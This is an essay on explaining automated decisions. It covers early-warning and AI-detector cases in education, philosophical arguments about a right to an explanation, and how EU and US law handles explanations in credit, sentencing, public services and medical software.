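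The same outlet's investigation, *False Alarm*, reported that an internal analysis by the state had found a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. A false alarm was a student whom the system expected not to graduate on time and who did. Perdomo and colleagues, on the other hand, found the predictions more accurate for non-white students than for white ones. Both can be true, because they measure different things. Take two invented groups of 1,000 students, and use the state-wide results for both, so that 70% of flagged students and 97% of the others graduate on time:

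| | Group with few flags | Group with many flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 100, of whom 70 graduate | 500, of whom 350 graduate |
| **Not flagged** | 900, of whom 873 graduate | 500, of whom 485 graduate |
| **Share of graduates who had a flag** | 7% | 42% |

A flag means exactly the same in both groups, yet a student who is going to graduate is almost six times as likely to be flagged in the second group. The second group gets more tutoring if that is what a flag brings, but it bears most of the harm if a flag mainly lowers teachers' expectations. Perdomo and colleagues also worried that the differences in accuracy could put white students ahead of non-white students who were equally at risk when schools handed out help.

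To test whether the flags helped students, Perdomo and colleagues compared those just on either side of the line between risk categories. These students are nearly alike except for the label, so any jump in graduation rates at the line could be attributed to the label. The researchers estimated that the higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so it may have helped a little or not at all. The estimate applies only to students near the line, so it is little guide to the effect on those at highest risk. In two earlier randomised trials elsewhere, in 73 schools and 41 schools, early-warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence and had little other detectable effect.

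Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. Wisconsin's districts are so unequal that once you know which school a child attends, the child's own test scores, race and gender add little to the forecast. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They calculated that sending help to schools like these would do at least as much good as sending it to flagged individuals. It would also be much easier to justify, since nobody would have to explain a personal probability that combined more than 40 features. The Milwaukee student similarly wanted the state to use the figures to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas. Their conclusion depends on help working about equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate, and Perdomo and colleagues warned against applying it to places unlike Wisconsin.

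### AI detectors and findings of misconduct

A traditional plagiarism checker's result is fairly easy to explain, because the checker matches a passage to an earlier text and anyone can compare the two. An AI detector's result has no such source text behind it. According to *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide for universities from the law firm Steptoe, detectors look for patterns such as uniform sentences. They then return a percentage, which is easy to misread. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, defines it as the share of the text that its model attributes to AI, so 100% does not mean the model is certain.

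In November 2024 a professor at Adelphi University, on Long Island, gave a first-year student a zero for a history essay after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-written. The student, Orion Newby, is autistic and had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's support programme. He denied using AI to write it. His parents ran it through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university found him responsible anyway and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. The penalty was mild, but the family understood that a second finding could lead to expulsion.

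Newby went to court under the same New York procedure as Lederman. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled the finding on 28 January and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. One ground was an email in which the professor seemed to back away from the accusation and urged Newby to contest it. The judge took the email as undermining the case, though it could also be read as friendly advice on how to appeal. The university had not let Newby bring an adviser and had ignored the results from the other two detectors. The official who issued the finding had also handled the appeal.

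Marber ruled only on whether the university had followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision, and left open who wrote the essay and how accurate Turnitin is. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* incorrectly says the court found that Newby had not used AI to cheat. Nobody explained why one program had returned 100% and two others 0%. The software was secret and almost certainly inscrutable too, and the family could respond only with different numbers that were just as unexplained.

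The University of Minnesota won a case of this kind a few days later. It had expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, over an exam in 2024, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the decision on 2 February 2026. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the hearing panel had seen an AI-probability score but did not rely on detector evidence. It relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, on irrelevant sources and missing citations, and on inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. A grader's sense that a text "reads like AI" may be no easier to explain than a detector's score, but Yang had an advocate who could cross-examine the graders, which is not possible with a score. A federal court had dismissed a separate suit in October 2025, finding that the university's decision was reasoned and within its academic judgment, according to LCW's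 *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*.

Yale business student Thierry Rignol's lawsuit shows how hard it can be to tell how much a detector contributed to a punishment. A teaching assistant noticed the unusual length of his exam, and a professor then ran it through the AI detector GPTZero. The professor also compared an answer with ChatGPT's and found that Rignol did relatively poorly on the question where AI would have helped least. Yale first suspended him for a year for not being forthcoming with investigators who wanted the original file, and only later ruled that he had broken the exam rules. By August 2026 the case had run for 18 months and was still far from trial, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026).

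GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists six American suits by students or their parents. A student won one, schools won two, and three are still pending. No detector was named in two of the six. GradPilot sells help with essays, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. By its account, no court has yet held that a detector is unlawful in itself, and students have won when the procedure was bad.

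Students have also won some more recent disputes over suspected AI use and lost others. A student at the University of Houston-Downtown got an F overturned on appeal, according to *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026). Tatarstan's supreme court confirmed that a university had unlawfully expelled a linguistics student over her diploma thesis, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Суд признал незаконным отчисление студентки из-за подозрений в использовании ИИ* (2026). A court in Dubai upheld a master's student's dismissal over a thesis with fabricated references, according to *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026). Fabricated references are a different kind of evidence, because anyone can check whether the sources exist.

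There are good reasons to doubt the scores themselves. Steptoe cites 2023 research by Weixin Liang, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who found that detectors consistently mistook the work of non-native English writers for AI text, though both detectors and language models have changed since then. GradPilot notes that in August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against a company that advertised its detector as 98% accurate when it was right about 53% of the time. Steptoe advises universities to treat a detector's result as a lead to follow up, and to let students challenge its reliability. The first suggestion is more useful, because a student can say that detectors often err but can't show where this one went wrong. Evidence about how the work was written tends to work. For example, a student at the University of California, Davis, whom GPTZero had flagged in 2023, cleared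 his name with his document's edit history.

### Who gets as far as a dispute

None of the people affected in these cases got an explanation of their score. Houston's teachers never learned how SAS had reached their numbers, and Newby never learned why Turnitin had flagged his essay. Those who got relief had a score set aside or persuaded someone to look at other evidence. The judges mostly asked whether a person had been able to check or respond to the score, which a court can decide without understanding the model.

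These cases don't show how often such scores are wrong, because only some disputes reach court or the press. Suing is expensive. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs to overturn a workshop and a mark on his record, and the Houston teachers had the backing of a union with over 6,100 members. A student who accepts the workshop, whether innocent or guilty, doesn't appear in the law reports. Universities also settle many accusations internally, and journalists prefer the ones with an absurd detail. Suits by people who know they cheated are probably rarer than suits by people who know they didn't, though lawyers and judges can't be sure who cheated.

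The bias also runs the other way, because people can only dispute a score that they know about. A Wisconsin eighth-grader labeled high-risk had nothing to appeal and usually didn't know the label existed, so the least disputed system in this group may have affected the most children. England in 2020 was an exception, because every student got a result on the same morning and could soon compare it with the grade their school had proposed. That is why the share of lowered grades is known to a decimal place, and why the system was withdrawn after four days.

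## Why should anyone be owed an explanation?

Newby cleared his record without learning why Turnitin had flagged his essay, and Houston's teachers won a settlement without finding out how SAS had scored them. If people can get relief without an explanation, the claim that institutions owe them one needs an argument. Philosophers have offered several arguments, which support different kinds of explanation for different people. Others deny that there is any general right to an explanation.

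### To plan and to defend oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a scoring model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers, and some who lost their jobs over it could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses their case to introduce an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their case to decision-makers, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected.
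2. Some institutions hold power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, and opaque decisions there threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that everyone could reasonably accept.

She has a fairly modest explanation in mind. The institution states its rules, its reasons for them and what generally causes people to succeed under them, but it need not trace how the software processed one person's data. Australia's automated system for recovering welfare debts shows how this can be enough. The system averaged yearly income across fortnights. Suppose a seasonal worker earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claimed benefits in the other 13, when they earned nothing. The system would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight and calculate that the worker had claimed too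 much. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging rule, people could dispute their debts without being told how the system had processed their own data.

One objection to the third premise is that evidence of unfairness could take the place of an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. He never got an explanation, but a friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father used that information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that the father was a retired lawyer. Most applicants would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it was any good, so they would need the employer's reasons for using it before they could object.

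The fourth premise is harder to defend. A simple explanation of a complex model may leave out what a person needs to know, an accurate one may be useless without an expert, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh would have institutions state their rules in general terms and provide free advisers, like welfare caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people who got a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to call about which form was missing. She would bar a model from high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements if people have no chance to understand how to meet its rules. She would accept looser explanations for decisions that hand out benefits, so a school would have to explain an expulsion more fully than a scholarship.

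Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) deny that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation by itself, and think legality, fairness and trust are better grounds. An explanation helps people defend themselves only if it is true and someone can check it. They argue that requiring such explanations makes decisions worse when the right criteria emerge only during judging. For instance, a marker who may reward only what the mark scheme lists has to ignore a good answer that nobody foresaw. Their objection applies most to essays, admissions and hiring, and hardly at all to a rule that an institution has already fixed, such as the imaginary college's 50% line.

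### To get mistakes corrected

Suppose the college flags a student for poor attendance and poor quiz marks. If the register is wrong, the student needs to see the data, and an explanation of the model would add little. If the register is right but the absences were for hospital treatment, the student needs to know that attendance affected the score to see that the treatment is worth mentioning. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, similarly argues that people can often find errors of fact once they see the data, but sees no good alternative to an explanation when the reasoning is at fault. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, also base the right to an explanation in court on the value of being able to contest decisions.

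Newby won without an explanation, but he was disputing a claim about something that had already happened, and there was other evidence about it, including results from two other detectors. A student predicted to fail in June can't prove in October that they will pass, so they have little to dispute except the reasoning behind the prediction. An explanation is also no use to a student who has nobody to take it to. Similarly, Vredenburgh says that knowing why an agency refused someone state benefits won't help them overturn the refusal unless there is an appeals process.

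### Because power has to answer to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, is concerned more with everyone else than with the person affected. He defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Those who hold it must have a right to it and use it within limits. A community has really imposed these conditions only if its members can tell whether the powerful are meeting them. So anyone who exercises power through a learned system must be able to explain its decisions in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow.

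Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day, 1,000 people order others to pick up litter, and none can show that they have the right to do so. He concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority.

On Lazar's view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and an account of the whole system is often enough. The argument therefore applies even when the people affected never complain. Wisconsin's schoolchildren could not ask about scores they had never heard of, but the state's citizens could still ask why a public agency was using race to predict who would graduate. Lazar would also want to know whether an equally good model would have treated particular people differently, and who chose between the models.

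England's 2020 grades are an awkward case for him. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, points out that they pass his tests: the education secretary had authorised the method, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. The public still condemned it, because it favoured private schools. Pamuk thinks governments owe the public a justification of the whole system, including its aims and who gains and loses. In England that meant explaining why the government gave so much weight to preventing grade inflation, a choice voters could judge without technical knowledge.

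Pamuk is wary of explanations that tell individuals what to change, because they can increase an institution's control over them. She imagines parents learning from a child-protection system what they must do to keep their child, which might include moving house. They would have little choice but to obey and no way to judge the advice.

Both versions of the argument apply most clearly to state schools and exam boards. They apply less strongly to a tutoring app, since a family that dislikes it can usually stop using it.

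### Because a mark is meant to teach

Another argument comes from education, and it would hold even if every score were correct and nobody wanted to appeal. A mark during a course is supposed to help the student improve as well as record how well they did. Two students can both get 12 out of 20 for an essay, one because of weak evidence and the other because of a muddled structure. If the software returns only the score, neither student learns what to work on, even if the score is accurate.

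The argument is weaker for recommendations. Kieser and colleagues describe tutoring systems as having an inner loop, which gives hints and feedback on the current task, and an outer loop, which uses the results to plan later tasks. Feedback is hardly feedback if it gives no reasons, but a student can learn from a well-chosen exercise without knowing why it was chosen. A reason may still help, because a student who knows that an exercise is for practising denominators can concentrate on them.

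Students often need an explanation of essays or fractions, not of the software that marks their work, because a correct worked solution teaches the same thing however the program arrived at the mark. But suppose the comments criticise the evidence in an essay when the program took marks off for short sentences. The student will improve the evidence and get the same mark again. The argument also has less force for final exams, which mainly certify what students can do.

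### Medicine accepts treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew on such gaps in medical knowledge to argue against putting explainability before accuracy. As Buijsman summarises the argument, doctors have a duty to prevent harm, and less accurate systems harm patients by missing diseases or sending people for unnecessary tests, so accuracy should come first where medicine does not understand the underlying causes. A convincing explanation can also harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because of a theory about how breast cancer returns, until trials showed it was false. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable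 systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice".

Buijsman's own reply is also about outcomes. In most high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision, and a more accurate system doesn't improve decisions if that person ignores it or stops thinking. In an experiment he cites on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55.5% of the time, while people who saw advice from a system with 86% accuracy were right 53.9% of the time. This is good evidence that accuracy is not enough, but it doesn't show that explanations would help, and Buijsman concedes that current explanation methods have made little difference in most studies.

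The comparison with drugs also gives schools less reason to use unexplained systems than it seems to. Aspirin was accepted because patients who took it felt better. The equivalent evidence for an early-warning system would be a trial in which students did better because their school used it. Wisconsin's experience suggests that accurate predictions are no substitute for that evidence. A school that uses London's argument to avoid explaining its system should have to show that such a trial has been done.

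Patients can also refuse a drug. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) base the right on trust and hold that informed consent implies a claim to an explanation afterwards. Most pupils, however, never consented to a scoring system.

### Is a right the best remedy?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, either of one decision or of a whole system. They argue that each version of the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a worse way of getting what matters. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science.

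Discrimination is an example that supports their view. Wisconsin compared results across many students and found a higher rate of false alarms for Black students, which an explanation of one student's score would not have revealed.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. This step is less convincing, because a right to a hearing also makes no difference in many cases, and nobody knows beforehand when it will. A right that takes little work to satisfy can be worth having for rare cases, while one that takes a lot may not be. Their argument is therefore stronger against detailed accounts of individual decisions than against the general statement of rules that Vredenburgh wants.

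### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

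John Zerilli and colleagues think that critics of opaque software apply a double standard. Judges and officials often act on hunches and give respectable reasons afterwards, and nobody demands a record of their brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but think it should require only the sort of reasons from software that people give one another.

One reply is that a person's stated reasons are useful even when they don't accurately describe that person's thinking. If a teacher says that an essay got a C for lack of evidence, a colleague can check the essay, the student can point to a paragraph the teacher missed, and the teacher can change the mark. The teacher also has to apply the same standard to other essays or explain why not. Teachers can face questions, as Yang's graders could. A language model can answer questions about its marks, but somebody else has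 to take responsibility for the answers.

A supplier's design choices can also affect every district that buys its system, whereas a prejudiced teacher affects only a few classes. Lazar makes this point about the company behind COMPAS, whose chief executive could influence decisions across dozens of jurisdictions.

The comparison does not always favour people, though. A researcher can run a model on 10,000 old cases, change one feature and see how the output changes, which nobody can do with a teacher. An official who has no time to question a score, or no power to depart from it, adds little beyond formal approval.

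### Judging one student by others like them

Suppose 100 students sit an exam, and a camera that doesn't show faces records 90 of them copying. The chance that any particular student copied is 90%. Few people would let the school punish a student on that basis alone. The school might reasonably make all 100 sit the exam again, because a resit, unlike punishment, doesn't imply that a particular student did something wrong. Philosophers of law have long argued over cases like this, and a common explanation for the reluctance to punish is that the 90% figure would be the same for a student who hadn't copied, so it has no connection with what any particular student did.

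Some people answer that all evidence is statistical, because we can trust a witness only as far as similar witnesses have been right. That may be so, but the witness, at least, would probably have said something else if the student hadn't copied.

Statistics about similar people can therefore justify some treatments and not others. In Kieser and colleagues' imaginary early-warning system, 30 of the 80 flagged students fail. Suppose the school offers all 80 a place at summer school, all accept, and half of those who would have failed now pass. Summer school then helps only 15 of the 80 pass, but it may still be a good use of the money. If the school instead made all 80 repeat the year, it would hold back 50 students who would have passed.

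Scores also vary in how much they depend on what the student has done, such as missing classes, rather than on circumstances such as living in a deprived neighbourhood. Lazar asks the powerful to make the right decision for the right reasons, and an explanation can show people whether they are being judged on their own conduct or on where they live.

### Who needs what

For some purposes, something other than an explanation may work better. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that someone can verify independently from those that nobody can. If a program transcribes a handwritten exam, a teacher can compare the result with the paper, so explaining how the program reads handwriting would waste time.

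Human review works best when the reviewer decides independently. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who decide without its advice and so can explain any refusal themselves. A university could handle requests for extensions the same way, if staff had time to read them. In medicine, Blackman found a compelling case against opaque systems that act alone, but not against all opaque systems.

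| Who | Purpose | What would satisfy them | What may serve better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student** | To learn from a mark or dispute a decision | Comments that give the real grounds for the mark; the data and main reasons behind the decision | For a dispute, an appeal to someone who can change the result |
| **Parent** | To decide whether to help, object or accept | A plain account of what the score means, how often it is wrong and what the school will do about it | A conversation with a teacher who knows the child |
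| **Teacher** | To decide whether to act on a flag | The main features behind the flag and how uncertain it is | The student's recent work, or a talk with the student |
| **Institution** | To decide whether to keep a system, and to defend its decisions | The system's rules, the reasons for its thresholds and its error rates for the institution's own students | A trial of whether students do better when staff use it |
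| **Regulator** | To check that a system is lawful and fair | Records of how it works, who designed it and who approved it | Tests that compare its errors across groups |
| **Developer** | To find and fix faults | A detailed technical account of where the model goes wrong and why | Tests on new and deliberately difficult cases |

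## What must be explained by law in credit, public services, sentencing and medicine?

Legislators have mostly required explanations for particular kinds of decisions rather than settling whether people have a general right to one. A borrower who is refused credit can therefore often demand reasons when a defendant or a patient can't. The European Union comes closest to a general rule, because its data protection law covers automated decisions in almost any field. Newer laws, including the EU's AI Act and a Colorado statute, deal specifically with high-stakes AI systems.

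### The European dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

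Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. Under point (1)(h), someone facing an automated decision of this kind can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, but in neither article. The recital lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, and adds that such decisions should not concern a child. Recitals help judges interpret a regulation but create no duties by themselves, and this started a long argument. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it would not, because the legislators had left the word out of the binding text, and that Article 15 required at most a general description of the system. Selbst and Julia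 Powles answered that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

On the narrow reading, the imaginary college would only have to tell a flagged student that it compares attendance and quiz marks with those of past students. On the broader reading, it would also have to explain why it flagged this particular student, including the 68% score and the 50% line.

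### When a score counts as a decision

A company that only sells scores could try to escape both articles by saying that its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument after a lender turned down a woman known in court papers as OQ. She asked the agency for her data and wanted it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the features and their weights secret.

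The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in December 2023, in what Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted was its first judgment on Article 22. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the third condition, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency makes an automated decision by producing it.

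The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded the logic from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have supplied it because banks generally don't have it. Houston's teachers were in much the same position, since their district made the decisions and SAS held the method.

The ruling also affects whether an agency may score people at all. The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains, so SCHUFA's scoring is lawful only under one of the exceptions. But whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the agency's customers use it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses nearly everybody below a cutoff, but only information at a bank whose staff weigh it against an applicant's circumstances. The judges gave no figure for how strongly a customer must rely on the score,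 and an agency may not know how each customer uses it.

### What the explanation must contain

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that everything it had not already told her was a trade secret.

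It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score and other information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this explanation, though easy to understand, did not match the profile behind the refusal.

The court appointed an expert to work out what information CK would need. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the information was accurate.

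In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled the old dispute by recognising "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. However complex the calculation, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data in a concise, easily understood form. If the real profile differed from the one it sent her, it must also explain how it arrived at the real one.

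A formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because most people could not follow either. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The college could tell its flagged student that good quiz marks would have made the score 8% instead of 68% and prevented the flag. Such a statement is harder to produce for a model with many interacting features.

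The CJEU was right that a formula alone would have been useless to most customers. But a statement of how different data would have changed the result is hard to check. CK would have had to trust the agency, which had apparently misinformed her already. The expert's list would have let her, or somebody helping her, repeat the calculation. The judges did not adopt that list, but their reasoning does not stop an organisation from providing a formula along with a plain explanation.

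The CJEU ruled that an organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk was incompatible with the GDPR. In Houston, Judge Smith had instead left SAS's trade secret intact and put the school district's dismissal policy at risk.

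The remedy can also be slow, as it was for CK. An Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019, and its decision was final. The City of Vienna then refused to enforce it because it considered that the agency had already provided enough information. More than five years later, the parties were still disputing what she was entitled to know about a refusal involving €10 a month.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

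In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have rewritten Article 22 to say when organisations may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the response from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, because the Council's first draft appeared to drop this change.

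The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, described Article 22 as a right again but changed the exception for contracts so that an organisation could rely on it even if a human could have made the decision. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then argue more easily that it needed to automate its refusals.

The draft would also let organisations refuse access requests made with abusive intent, for instance to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. This matters because the right to an explanation is part of the right of access. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports a March 2026 ruling that organisations may already refuse a request made solely to seek compensation. Someone who wants to know why a bank turned them down has a different purpose and should be able to get an answer under either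 rule.

On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on the Digital Omnibus. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. The institutions cannot negotiate a final text until Parliament does, so Articles 15 and 22 remain as they were when the judges interpreted them.

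### American lenders must give specific reasons

Congress gave American borrowers a right to reasons much earlier, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must normally tell the applicant within 30 days, and must either include the reasons or explain how to get them. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

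The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B does not let lenders tell applicants only that they failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. The official commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, which are standard phrases linked to the features in a scoring model. To choose the codes, a lender finds the features on which the refused applicant fell furthest below the average. Under the commentary, this may be the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

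Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant gets 165. These are invented figures for the four features in its model:

| | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment history** | 60 | 72 | 92 |
| **Debt compared with credit limits** | 35 | 60 | 62 |
| **Length of credit history** | 30 | 38 | 64 |
| **Recent applications for credit** | 40 | 32 | 34 |
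| **Total** | 165 | 202 | 252 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant lost 25 points on debt and 12 on payment history, so a lender whose letter gives two reasons would name those. Compared with all applicants, the biggest gaps are 34 points for length of credit history and 32 for payment history, so the lender would leave debt out. Both letters would describe the same model correctly, but the first gives the applicant something to work on, while the second leads with length of credit history, which mostly improves with time.

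Neither letter states what it would take to get the loan. The applicant is 35 points short, and matching the debt level of those who just passed would add only 25. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant what would be enough, or to explain why a feature matters. In the commentary's example, if the age of a car was a principal reason for the denial, the lender must state it, even though the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The rule therefore deals with secrecy but leaves the problem that Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitiveness.

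The points method works because each feature in this model contributes separately. When features interact, as they do in the college's table, the lender has to choose another way to divide up the result. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that they could not use a model so complex that they could not identify specific reasons for a refusal. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that they could not tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if the real reason was something else. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of particular purchases would have to say more than "purchasing history".

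The circulars explain how the bureau reads the law and create no duties themselves. The bureau can withdraw guidance without changing the regulation, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Lenders with complex models would have to give specific reasons even without the circulars, because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

### Sentencing scores and benefit cuts

American defendants have no equivalent statute and have had to rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The COMPAS tool rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the tool's developer kept its weights secret.

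Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records used to calculate his score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The first reason is weak, because a badly weighted formula can produce a misleading score from correct data. On the second, the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to explain which other factors support the sentence.

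The court also ordered that the scores come with written warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies suggest the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. These warnings give judges useful information about COMPAS, but don't help them tell whether it has misclassified the person being sentenced.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged cuts to their budgets under a public care programme. The state set the budgets each year with a formula, which it treated as a trade secret, and its notices of the cuts did not explain the reasons for them. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the notices were inadequate. In 2016 the trial judge, Lynn Winmill, found the formula too unreliable for setting budgets and the appeals process deficient. The state later agreed to replace the formula.

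The Idaho and Loomis cases ended differently partly because Idaho's formula set the budget, whereas Loomis's judge could in principle have ignored the score. The SCHUFA ruling depends on the same distinction. An institution may therefore be able to reduce its obligations to people by having an official approve each result, so courts need to look at what officials actually do with a score. The German court did this when it found that banks almost always followed SCHUFA's scores.

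### Medical software: reasons for the clinician

American law on medical software encourages developers to explain recommendations to doctors, not to patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but since 2016 a federal statute has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device. The exclusion applies only if clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The software must also meet other conditions. For example, software that analyses medical images is a device however well its recommendations are explained.

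The FDA's guidance recommends that developers plainly describe the program's logic, the data behind it and the results of its testing, and point out when relevant patient data are missing. A clinician who reviews this information could catch a mistake like the one in Caruana's pneumonia model, where asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Such a review is much less realistic in an emergency, when the clinician has no time to check.

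The agency revised this guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to apply the device rules to a program just because it offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Developers can still sell software whose basis nobody can review, but it must meet the device rules, which may require evidence that it is safe and effective. Providing an explanation is therefore one way for developers to avoid closer regulation, and these rules give patients no claim if the explanation is missing.

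### How the duties compare

| | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU data protection** | A significant decision made solely by automated means, including a score on which others rely strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The person, on request | Human review and a chance to contest; a complaint to the authority or a court |
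| **US credit** | Refusal of credit or another adverse decision about it | The specific principal reasons | The applicant | A lawsuit for damages |
| **Sentencing in Wisconsin** | Use of a COMPAS score | Warnings about the tool; other factors that support the sentence | The judge gets the warnings and the defendant hears the reasons | An appeal against the sentence |
| **Idaho care budgets** | A cut in a person's budget | Why the budget fell, in enough detail to contest it | The person receiving care | A hearing; a court order against the cut |
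| **US medical software** | A developer wants to avoid regulation as a device | The basis for each recommendation | The clinician | The FDA can apply the device rules |

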